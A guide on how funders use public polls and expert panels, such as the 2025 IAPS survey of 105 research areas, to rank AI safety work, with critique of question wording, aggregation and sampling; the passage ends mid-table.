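# Asking the public and expert panels which AI safety work to fund

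## What these surveys and panels ask, and why funders ask it

AI safety work is research, and activity supporting it, that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, developing methods for getting a model to do what its operators intend (called alignment), protecting models from theft, and training people to do this work. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund it, and some of them ask members of the public or panels of specialists where the money should go. This is a form of elicitation, which means collecting people's judgments or preferences by a set procedure in order to compare and combine them.

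Funders ask the public and expert panels what to fund because their budgets are limited. In any given period, people propose more safety work than a funder can pay for, so every grant uses money that could have gone to the best proposal left unfunded.

### Who pays, and how much

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mostly spends the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

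The figures for other foundations are smaller and rougher. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest that often relies on best guesses from public information, puts the running total for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, at $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million by June. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million this year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, typically spends $30–40 million across about 100 grants. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a newer funder. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it is finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people.

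The British government funds AI safety work through the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026), the government promised the institute a further £120 million, alongside £165 million for a biosecurity initiative. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a grant fund that had £27 million for some 60 projects in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* also lists Anthropic, the foundation Schmidt Sciences and an Australian government institute as backers, so one fund can combine public, corporate and charitable money. A backer does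 not necessarily help choose the projects. OpenAI said that its contribution would not "influence the existing process" of selection, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

The foundations' figures for 2026 add up to roughly $1.5 billion, about two thirds of it from Coefficient Giving. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because some grants appear in two funders' totals and the sum excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers.

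Even with budgets growing this fast, money is still scarce to some extent. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, even good ones, but it names staff time as its main constraint. Where that is so, a ranking of research areas mainly helps grant investigators decide where to look first. More donors may soon be in this position. Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI might add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, if they go ahead and the new donors spend a tenth of their assets annually. Only some of that would go to AI safety, but many of the donors would presumably start without grantmaking staff.

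### Importance, tractability, neglectedness and marginal value

Four terms recur when funders compare options. The importance of a problem is how much harm solving it would prevent. Its tractability is how much progress a given sum of money would buy in a given time. Its neglectedness is how little work or money already goes to it. Marginal value is how much good the next dollar given to an option would do, as opposed to the value of the option as a whole. It is what a funder with money to give most needs to know.

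It can come apart from importance quite badly. Suppose a funder has $1 million to place for two years and two problems to choose between (the numbers are invented):

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided if someone solves the problem | 1,000 units | 300 units |
| Money already going to it each year | $200 million | $5 million |
| Share of the problem that the next $1 million would solve in two years | 0.1% | 1% |
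| Harm avoided by the next $1 million | 1 unit | 3 units |

Problem A is more than three times as important as B, so respondents who rank the two by importance will put it first. But the next million dollars does three times as much good in B. A already receives $200 million a year, so other funders have paid for the obvious projects and hired the best-placed people, and another million there adds little.

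B's advantage shrinks as it receives more money and the cheapest gains are used up. Once a further million would solve only a third of one per cent of B, another million does about as much good on either problem, since 300 × 0.33% is again about 1 unit. So a funder with $1 million should give all of it to B, while a funder with $200 million will probably end up funding both. Which problem is the higher priority here depends on how much money there is to spend.

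In this example, neglectedness matters because it raises tractability. B's next million achieves more because B has received so little funding already. If respondents took this into account when they judged what a million would achieve, a funder who multiplies their scores for importance, tractability and neglectedness will count neglectedness twice. Under another common definition, tractability means progress per percentage increase in resources, and the three factors can be multiplied without double counting. The questionnaire therefore needs to state which definition it uses.

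Neglectedness is the easiest of the four quantities to establish without asking anyone's opinion, because it can be counted. *AI safety ecosystem research notes* (2026) describes several weeks of work for the research programme MATS on the headcount and annual spending of every AI safety organisation its author could find. Funders act on judgments about neglectedness. Berger stressed the importance of American democracy to Smith, but said his foundation does not spend more on it because other people already support it.

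Some funders set a threshold for marginal value and fund whatever meets it. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective programmes for saving and improving lives, set its threshold in late 2025 at eight times a fixed benchmark. AI safety funders have no comparably settled threshold. Much of the harm at issue has never happened, so nobody can measure how much of it a grant prevented, and funders have to rely on judgment.

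### Judgments of value and judgments of fact

Whose judgment, though? The table mixes two kinds. To say that A stands for 1,000 units of harm and B for 300, someone has to decide how many lost jobs weigh as much as one death, or how a harm that people suffer now compares with a larger one that may never come. These are questions of value. Training in machine learning gives nobody special authority over them, and the people who would bear the harm have a good claim to a say. The 0.1% and the 1%, on the other hand, are forecasts of what researchers would achieve with a million dollars in two years. They are right or wrong, and someone who has run such projects will probably forecast better than a citizen picked at random. (Importance itself has a factual part, since it depends on how likely the harm is as well as on how bad it would be.)

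Either kind of judgment can overturn the recommendation. If the public thinks B's harms are only a quarter as grave as the funder assumed, B's 3 units become 0.75 and A becomes the better choice. If specialists think the next million would solve 0.3% of B instead of 1%, B drops to 0.9, again below A. A single overall "priority" score doesn't show which judgment lowered B's value. The funder would want to know, because new research methods might resolve the specialists' doubts but wouldn't change how grave the public thinks the harms are.

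Real questionnaires do not separate how serious a risk is from whether action would reduce it. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in the autumn of 2019. They asked how important it was for tech companies and governments to "carefully manage" each of several issues over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers gave the risks of US-China competition over AI an average of 1.77, compared with 2.52 in an earlier sample of the American public. Because of the question's wording, we can't tell whether the researchers thought the risk was less serious than the public did, or thought it was real but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would help, a possibility Zhang and colleagues raise.

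People disagree about how far the public's values should bind a funder. Berger told Smith that philanthropy has a natural role in causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority and no market. A foundation that agrees might even read a low public score as a hint that a problem is neglected. The argument seems much weaker for a government institute, which spends taxes, and for an AI company, whose own products create some of the risk. The public is also sometimes more worried than researchers are. Zhang and colleagues found that Americans in general placed more importance than the researchers did on value alignment, defined in the study as AI systems being safe, trustworthy and in line with human values.

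The specialists' knowledge has limits too. An expert in machine learning can know little about what a safety grant pays for, and only 15% of the researchers in that survey called themselves "very familiar" with AI safety, which the questionnaire defined as having worked on it.

### Why an attitude cannot guide an allocation

Zhang and colleagues also asked the researchers a broader question, "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?" 68% said it should be prioritized more. In a similar 2016 survey, 47% did, but the definition of AI safety changed between the two surveys, which may explain part of the rise.

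Advocates of AI safety can fairly cite the 68%, but a funder cannot use it to divide a budget. Someone who wants an extra $1 million for the field gives the same answer as someone who wants an extra $1 billion, and neither has to say what should lose money to pay for it. The questionnaire's definition was also broad, covering robustness, trustworthiness and obedience to the operator's intentions, so two people who agree on "more" may want entirely different projects. "Today" in the question meant 2019. Spending has grown enormously since then, and the answers don't show how much those respondents would have considered enough.

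Asking about many issues one at a time does not fix this, because a respondent can call all of them important. The 2019 researchers nearly did. Each rated five issues from a list of 13, and most issues averaged about 2.5 out of 3. Hiring bias and technological unemployment averaged roughly 0.3 lower, and US-China competition averaged about 1.8. If a funder split $13 million in proportion to these rounded averages, ten issues would get about $1.04 million each, two would get $0.92 million each, and US-China competition would get $0.75 million. This is close to an equal split, and the small differences reflect how people use a four-point scale at least as much as any view about money.

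Choosing under a budget is a different task. A respondent might have $10 million to divide among five research areas over two years, so money given to one area can't go to the others. People find this harder, and they may know too little to do it well, but their answers do bear on the funder's decision.

Attitude surveys have other uses. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, name three: understanding what people believe and how they behave, tracking the effects of AI on society, and giving the people it affects some voice in its governance. Such a survey could help a minister judge whether voters want a safety institute, but how the institute should spend its grant budget is a separate question.

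### From attitude surveys to rankings

Attitude surveys came first and are still far more common than surveys that rank risks or research areas. Early examples include the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults and the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. The database that Dreksler and colleagues draw on holds about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. Since 2023, a few groups have tried to rank risks and research areas. A 2023 poll for OpenAI asked respondents to choose between two options at a time. The 2025 *Expert Survey* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked specialists to rate 105 research areas separately on importance and tractability. A 2026 study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one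 another's answers and reasons.

### The steps of the task

Anyone who runs an exercise of this kind has seven things to settle, roughly in this order:

1. Write the question and the option list, meaning the research areas, risks, projects or grants among which respondents will choose. The sum of money and the period belong in the question.
2. Choose who answers. If the question has a part about values and a part about facts, the two parts may need different people.
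3. Pick a ballot format, the form in which a respondent records a judgment: a rating, a ranking, a choice between two options or a division of a budget.
4. Decide whether respondents will deliberate. Experts can do so through a Delphi study. For the public there is the deliberative poll, in which a sample of people answer a survey, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and answer again.
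5. Fix the aggregation rule, which turns the many individual answers into one score, ranking or budget. It is best to do this before anyone has seen the answers.
6. Check stability, the degree to which the result stays the same when the sample, the wording, the method or the date changes.
7. Use the result in a funding decision, whether as a filter on proposals, as advice to the staff who choose, or as a formula that divides the money directly. The funder should know which of these it has in mind before anyone starts on the question, since a list of broad research areas may serve well enough as advice and be useless for choosing between two grants in the same area.

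## Writing the question and the list of options

Respondents can choose only from the options they are given, so whoever writes the list partly determines the result. The wording of the question also affects which options they choose.

### What kind of thing to list

An option can be a risk (criminals using AI to attack hospital computers), a research area (testing how well models can hack), a project (a new set of hacking tests, for $600,000 over 18 months) or a grant (a project with a named applicant). Almost anyone can say how bad a risk would be. Judging a research area takes knowledge of the field, and judging a grant takes a few hours with the proposal and some idea of how capable the applicants are.

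Questions with broad options are easier to answer but leave more for the funder to work out. In an invented example, proposals in area A avert 2 to 4 units of harm per million dollars, with an average of 3, while proposals in area B avert 0 to 8, with an average of 2. Specialists who rank the areas by average will put A first, even though the best proposal is in B. Their ranking would help a funder decide where to call for proposals, but not which proposals to accept.

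### The 2025 survey of 105 research areas

IAPS made the most detailed attempt to rank research areas. The team took its first list mostly from a 2024 review of open problems in the safety of large language models. In October and November 2024 it went through the list one-to-one with about 15 specialists, who suggested additions, cuts and rewordings. The final list had 105 areas in 20 categories, all technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings, including the hardware. It left out governance and policy, so a funder can't use the results to judge whether a technical project is better than a policy one. In December a small group tried out the questionnaire in individual sessions, and the team used their comments to clarify the rating scales, the descriptions and the introduction.

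Respondents picked one or more categories that matched their expertise. For each area in those categories, they read a short description and rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They could also answer "don't know" or skip the area.

The importance statement was that solving an area's main problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would make severe harm from AI much less likely. IAPS defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or economic damage above $10 billion. The tractability statement was that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would produce "significant, measurable advancements" in addressing the sub-area's underlying challenges.

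IAPS invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written the papers it chose as examples of each area, and 53 of them answered between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025. It gives the response rate as 10.6%, although 53 out of 515 is 10.3%. The respondents made 546 assessments, about ten each. The published average of 5.2 per respondent appears to be an error, since 5.2 is the number of assessments per area. Among the 43 who gave personal details, about half were academics and only one worked mainly for a government.

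To rank the areas, the team multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability and called the product "promise". It ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions. These were the top five, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise (maximum 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
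| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

IAPS also published a list of the 15 "most promising" areas. It says an area needed an average of at least 4 on both questions to be included, but two of the 15 scored lower on tractability: safety in groups of interacting agents (3.86) and research into how language models reason (3.50). Communication protocols between agents (ranked 16th) and fitting a model to several value systems at once (ranked 19th) meet the cut-off but are not on the list. Exactly 15 areas in the full results meet it, so someone may have counted them correctly and then listed the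 15 highest-ranked areas instead. Anyone using the list to allocate money should reapply the cut-off to the full table.

### The sum and the period

The tractability statement includes a sum and a deadline, which already makes it much better than asking whether an area "deserves more funding". The word "additional" also helps because it prompts respondents to allow for the money an area already receives, so IAPS was right not to multiply by neglectedness as well.

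But $10 million over two years suits some work much better than other work. IAPS listed nine areas with a large gap between importance and tractability:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling who and what can reach a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Checking hardware and software suppliers for tampering | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
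| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Encrypting weights and managing the keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Running models inside protected hardware | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting modified models and poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know but do not report | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
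| Training stronger systems with the help of weaker ones | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

Most of these are security engineering, which needs large teams and several years. Access control ties for third on importance but comes 44th overall. If IAPS had asked the same four people about $100 million over five years, and their average tractability rating had risen from 2.75 to 4.25, the product would have been 20.19 and access control would have tied for third overall. IAPS acknowledges that its terms put long or expensive research at a disadvantage, which is why it published the separate list.

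It also recommends larger programmes in AI security, lasting two to five years and costing more than $10 million. That doesn't quite follow, because nobody answered a question about a larger sum. A low tractability rating can mean either that the work costs more than $10 million or that money isn't the obstacle. An AI company controls access to its own models, for instance, and an outside grant can't make it install anything. In that case, a bigger programme would just waste more money. Asking about tractability twice, once at $10 million over two years and once at $100 million over five, would show which meaning respondents had in mind.

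Not everything at the bottom of the ranking is there because of the deadline. The last three places went to theoretical work on why deep learning succeeds, and its importance ratings were low as well, between 2.00 and 2.67. More time in the question would not have rescued it. (Only three people rated each of these areas, so this says little about specialists in general.)

Requiring "measurable" advancements may matter more than it seems to. Research on testing produces measurements almost by definition, whereas a new idea about alignment may take years to produce measurable results. IAPS found that nine of its 15 areas were about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. Specialists may well think this work is the best use of money, but the wording probably contributed to this result.

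The sum named in a question also becomes outdated as funders' budgets grow. In 2024, when IAPS wrote the question, $10 million was about 6% of Coefficient Giving's commitments for the year. In 2026 it will likely be below 1%. A funder of that size needs to know what the fifth or tenth $10 million spent in an area would achieve.

Even with a suitable sum of money, multiplying the two ratings doesn't give marginal value. The importance statement is about solving the whole problem, while the tractability statement is about making noticeable progress, which could mean solving a thousandth of the problem or a tenth. A direct question would be harder to answer but more useful: "What percentage of this risk would an additional $10 million remove within two years?"

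### What counts as harm

Without a definition, one respondent will think of job losses and another of human extinction. A numerical threshold avoids this, but it turns a question about size into something close to a yes-or-no question. Suppose solving one problem would prevent an accident that kills 200 people, and solving another would prevent a pandemic that kills ten million. A respondent could "strongly agree" that both are important by the IAPS definition. This may be one reason 40 of the 76 ranked areas averaged 4 or more on importance, compared with 17 on tractability.

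The two parts of the threshold are also oddly matched, because treating 100 deaths and $10 billion as equivalent values a life at $100 million. The definition doesn't say whether the 100 deaths must come from one event or can add up over years. Someone who studies biased medical software could reach 100 deaths by adding up small harms, while someone who studies bioweapons would think of a single attack.

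Other panels have used a higher threshold. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* describes a survey of 272 experts on harms defined as mass casualties or losses above $100 billion. An area that looks important at a $10 billion threshold could look minor at $100 billion, so nobody should merge rankings that use different thresholds. It would be better to have respondents choose from bands of expected deaths (under 100, 100 to 10,000, and so on) and, separately, from bands of economic loss. The funder could then decide how to weigh money against lives and state the weighting it chose.

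### How long to make the list

A longer list leaves out fewer options, but each option gets fewer answers. IAPS collected 546 assessments of 105 areas, about five per area, and 29 areas received too few to rank. If each person assessed ten areas, getting 20 assessments of every area would have required 210 respondents, or about 2,000 invitations at the survey's response rate. Alternatively, 546 assessments would have been enough to cover 27 areas with 20 each.

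Eight areas had only three importance ratings each, and all eight finished in either the top 12 or the bottom nine. Averages of three answers vary more than averages of 15, so options with few ratings tend to land near the top or bottom of a ranking. It's hard to separate this effect from real differences between the areas here, because the same few people often rated a whole category. Even so, one changed answer could reorder the very top of the list.

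The 29 unranked areas include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Too few specialists rated this work to show how important they think it is, but someone who reads only the ranking may think they consider it unimportant. IAPS suggests that the many machine learning academics among its respondents may have skewed the answers toward popular topics in their field. A published ranking should list unranked options next to the ranked ones.

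The number of top places a theme holds also depends on how finely the list divides it. IAPS reports that six of its top ten areas are about evaluating dangerous capabilities. Two of the ten, "cyber evaluations" and "quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities", describe largely overlapping work, though they come from different categories. If the list had combined them, evaluation would have held one place fewer. Counting a theme's top places can therefore mislead readers unless they also check how many entries the theme had on the list.

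The opposite mistake is to put several projects into one option. The top-ranked area includes forecasting new abilities, investigating whether scale alone produces them, and designing ways to discover scaling laws for particular tasks. Someone who strongly favours one of these and sees no point in the others has to give all three a single number. One respondent also worried that this research would help developers make models more capable, which could cancel out its safety benefits. Neither rating reflected that worry, because IAPS asked only about the benefits of research.

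### Letting respondents add options

IAPS let respondents name missing areas in a free-text box, and they suggested 16, equal to about 15% of the number already on the list. Nobody rated these additions because the survey was already running. The field also changed during the survey's ten weeks. IAPS mentions new challenges from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 models.

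One way around this is to add new options while people are still voting, as the 2023 poll for OpenAI did. But options added late get fewer votes, and some will duplicate existing ones. A funder with a few weeks to spare can instead ask a small group for suggestions, merge the duplicates, and then send everyone the same fixed list.

### Ratings and forced choices in public polls

Public polls usually ask about aims and policies rather than research areas, and the type of question has a large effect on the results.

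*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago. In late September 2026, the center interviewed 2,140 American adults from a panel recruited by random sampling and asked how important several aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Most also gave these ratings to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. About half gave them to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

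Like the researchers' ratings from 2019, these answers don't show which aim to pay for first. The tie for first place seems to have broken when a pollster made voters choose. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that voters leaned toward economic disruption when asked whether they worried more about economic disruption or AI escaping human control. This is only a hint, because the report gives no percentages and a worry is not the same as a priority for government.

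A forced choice has a different weakness, which is that the answer depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls on AI regulation, has twice asked Americans to choose between three policies, two at a time: a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, mandatory safety standards, and no regulation of AI systems themselves. Its *AIPI Toplines* gives the results for 1,228 people in January 2025, and its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives those for 1,007 likely voters in June 2026.

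| Choice offered | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 48% to 18% | 63% to 17% |
| Ban or safety standards | 20% to 58% | 21% to 66% |
| Safety standards or no regulation | 73% to 7% | 78% to 8% |

In June 2026, support for a ban was either 63% or 21%, depending on the other options. Similarly, 57% would ban local data centres if the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safety requirements, although the ban was worded identically. Few people want to stop AI when they are given a milder option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans would rather slow it down.

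Whether people can easily say "not sure" also affects the results. The AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of coordinating internationally and 26% against, with about a fifth undecided. Fox News (2026) made voters choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, and they split almost evenly, 51% to 49%. The comparison is loose because the wordings and samples also differ.

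Agree-or-disagree statements produce the highest figures. In the June 2026 poll, 82% to 86% agreed with each of three statements about keeping AI controllable, such as that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement, particularly when agreeing doesn't require them to give anything up. IAPS also used this format for both of its questions, so its ratings may be inflated too.

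Forced choices are usually more informative to a funder than ratings, provided the options are things it might fund. But they don't measure how strongly people feel, so a 51–49 split can come from two groups with strong views or from people who barely care.

### Arguments in the question, and who commissions it

Few members of the public know what a standards institute does, so a pollster who wants their view has to explain it. The January 2025 poll included a question about funding work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that then housed the US AI Safety Institute. Respondents first read that NIST "plays a key role" in AI and was "strapped for federal funding", and then read about a proposed foundation that could take private and philanthropic money to support the agency. Forty-three percent supported creating the foundation, 18% opposed it and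 39% were not sure.

The introduction gives only reasons to say yes. It leaves out, for example, the objection that AI companies could end up paying for the agency that writes their safety standards. Even so, two in five people had no opinion, which suggests that a paragraph of background isn't enough to produce one. The question also doesn't mention a sum or what else the money might buy. A funder could take the 43% as weak evidence that the idea wouldn't provoke a backlash, but not as a reason to choose it over another grant.

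The same poll gives a rough idea of how much a counterargument would have changed the result. When the question gave no arguments, 68% of respondents favoured mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI developers and 9% opposed them. The next question gave a case for the standards (protection from adversaries such as China) and a case against (burdensome rules that deter innovation), and the result shifted modestly, to 64% in favour and 15% against. But the same people answered both questions in a row and may have wanted to be consistent, so separate groups might have differed more.

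Support differed more between two questions about the AI Safety Institute. After a flattering paragraph about its mission, 56% supported giving it a permanent legal basis. Support fell to 47% in a second version, which left out most of that paragraph and described a bill that would also set up testing facilities and prize competitions. Since both the description and the proposal changed, we can't say which caused the drop. Transformer, the newsletter that commissioned the poll, reported the 56% in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. The article linked to the full results but left out the 47% and the NIST question.

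Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) described the AI Policy Institute as favouring a cautious approach to AI deployment. In June 2026 the institute found that 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and 18% were more excited. A month later Idaho Business Review's *Americans hold favorable views on AI benefits despite concerns* (2026) reported a survey commissioned by Build American AI, a group that campaigns for AI development, in which 56% of voters had a favourable view of AI and 36% did not. Each organisation asked about the side of public opinion that helps its case, but both results can be true, since many people see benefits in AI and still worry about it.

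Sponsors can usually shape a poll's results without inventing anything, because they choose the topics, the alternatives, the background text and the headline figure. The best check is whether someone with less at stake gets the same result. The AI Policy Institute's finding that voters favor caution in general passes that check. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, even though the question included the best-known argument for speed. The exact percentages are much less dependable. Across eight questions about federal oversight in the June 2026 poll, support ranged from 59% to 78%, and the AI Policy Institute itself says that the size of the majority depends on the question.

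A funder that writes its own survey is a sponsor too. IAPS told respondents at the start that their answers would help guide funding decisions, and it had invited many of them because they had published in the areas on the list. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. IAPS takes this as a strong signal for potential donors, but we'd also expect high ratings from people describing their own field to a potential funder. Because the survey was anonymous, IAPS couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own work.

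### Tasks or occupations

Specialists are also sensitive to wording, and the clearest evidence comes from forecasts. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine learning researchers since 2016. It words the question of when machines will be able to do all human work in two ways: when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when it will be possible to automate every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close.

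Researchers expect machines to do every task decades before occupations are fully automated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, puts the gap in the 2023 edition of a survey of researchers at more than 69 years. The latest edition dates from December 2024 and was published in September 2026, with 1,580 researchers in the analysis. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2042 and of full automation of occupations by 2098, a gap of 56 years. The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and framing may contribute.

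A funder who sees a forecast of 2042 might fund work that produces results within a few years, while one who sees 2098 might train new researchers. Most will see only the earlier date. AI Impacts' later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the media and others report the task figure, which gives that earlier date, far more often.

Rewording doesn't always matter this much. The latest survey also used three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Answers to the general version averaged 18.3%, and answers to all three together averaged 18.2%. The only way to know whether wording affects the answers to a question is to try more than one version, preferably on separate, randomly chosen groups. Dreksler and colleagues warn that survey results on AI depend heavily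 on framing, sampling and timing.

The AI Impacts series also includes a question on whether AI safety research should have more priority, and in 2016 just under half of respondents said it should. Like any attitude question, it doesn't specify an amount or what would lose funding. A version for funders might read: "A government has $100 million for AI research over the next two years. How much of it should go to safety, if the rest goes to medical uses of AI?" The answers would be in dollars, though they would depend on the alternative, as in any forced choice.

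### A checklist of wording faults

Most of these faults show up in the answers, so a pilot with 20 or 30 people can reveal many of them before the real survey starts.

| Fault | How it shows in the data | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No sum, or nothing to give up | Large majorities say "more", and nobody can turn the answers into a budget | State the sum, the period and the alternative use |
| Each aim rated separately | Most aims score high, and several tie at the top | Make respondents choose or divide a budget |
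| Sum or period too small for some options | Costly work scores high on importance and low on tractability | Ask about two sums and two periods |
| Low threshold for harm | Most options pass, whether they would save hundreds of lives or millions | Use bands of deaths and losses |
| List too long for the number of respondents | Many options go unranked, and rarely rated ones collect at the top and bottom | Shorten the list or recruit more people |
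| Overlapping options | Near-duplicates land close together, and one theme fills the top places | Merge them before the survey |
| Several projects in one option | Ratings vary widely, and comments describe different projects | Split the option |
| Missing options | Several people write in the same suggestion | Collect suggestions first, then fix the list |
| Statements to agree with | Agreement is high even for statements that conflict | Offer two opposing positions |
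| Weak or unrealistic alternative | Support for the same option jumps when its rival changes | Use alternatives the funder might really choose |
| Arguments for one side only | Support falls in a version that gives both sides | Give both cases, and compare with a version that gives neither |
| Unfamiliar subject | A third or more say "not sure", or answers change when that option is missing | Explain more, or ask someone else |
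| Respondents stand to gain | People rate their own field higher than outsiders do | Record each respondent's field and compare |
| Unit that people interpret differently | Two wordings of the same question give very different answers | Test both and report both |

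## Choosing who answers

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll. When a student association asked 273 Harvard undergraduates about the same sentence in 2024, about 40% agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The choice of respondents probably accounts for much of the 30-point gap, though the dates and settings also differed.

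### Three ways to sample the public

A probability panel starts from a list that covers nearly everyone. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) uses the panel run by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. To recruit members, the center writes to a random sample of addresses from the US Postal Service's file, encloses a small payment, and picks the adult in each household with the next birthday. In August 2024 it sampled 5,961 panel members for a survey on AI, and 5,410 (91%) answered. But most people invited to the panel never join or later drop out. Counting them, the center puts the cumulative response rate at 3%.

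Random selection lets a pollster say that the results describe American adults, within a margin of sampling error (here 1.6 percentage points). Pollsters also weight the answers, counting some people's more than others' so that the sample matches the population. With a cumulative response rate of 3%, the claim also depends on the assumption that, after weighting, people who joined think much like those who didn't.

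An opt-in panel, such as YouGov's, consists of people who signed themselves up, usually online and for small rewards. The pollster picks members who together resemble the population, then weights their answers. Results from the AP-NORC poll of September 2026 can illustrate the effect of weighting. In that poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans (Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*). If a sample had the same level of concern within each party but contained two Democrats for every Republican, the figure for the two parties together would be 67%. Counting each Republican twice would lower it to 62.5%, which is right if the parties are the same size.

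Weighting can't correct for something the pollster hasn't measured. People who answer online surveys for rewards may well be more at ease with AI than others of the same age, party and education, which would bias a poll about AI more than one about roads. A funder can report how a sample matched to the adult population answered, but any margin of error is only a rough guide. Opt-in panels are better for comparing two question wordings, each shown to a random half of the sample, because both halves share the same bias.

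Organisers usually fill a citizens' panel by lot. They write to several thousand random households, ask who would be willing to attend, and draw names from the volunteers within quotas for age, sex, region and education. A panel of 100 is a poor way to measure opinion, because its margin of error is about 10 points even before accounting for bias in who volunteers. It can show that a group with the population's mix of backgrounds reached a certain view after studying the question. People who give up two weekends to discuss AI probably have strong feelings about it, so a quota for prior attitude to AI is worth adding.

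### Why experts have no list

Pollsters can weight a public sample to match the population because they have census data. Nobody has a census of AI experts or an agreed definition of who counts as one, so Pew leaves its expert results unweighted and says they represent only the people who responded.

Organisers use several substitutes. IAPS invited authors who knew the areas on its list well, but the selection depended on what the organisers had read. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from six leading machine learning venues, a rule that anyone can check and repeat. But most of these authors don't work on safety, and Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers publish less than they used to. Pew used a broader list of authors and speakers from 21 conferences on research, business, policy and ethics, but it included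 only people living in the United States.

Other organisers invite people they know. Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), surveyed AI safety experts for Meta Coordination Forum 2023, a meeting about effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Organisers can also survey whoever comes to an event, as those of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security did.

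| Starting list | Survey | Invited | Answers analysed | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of chosen papers | IAPS | 515 | 53 | Authors the organisers hadn't read |
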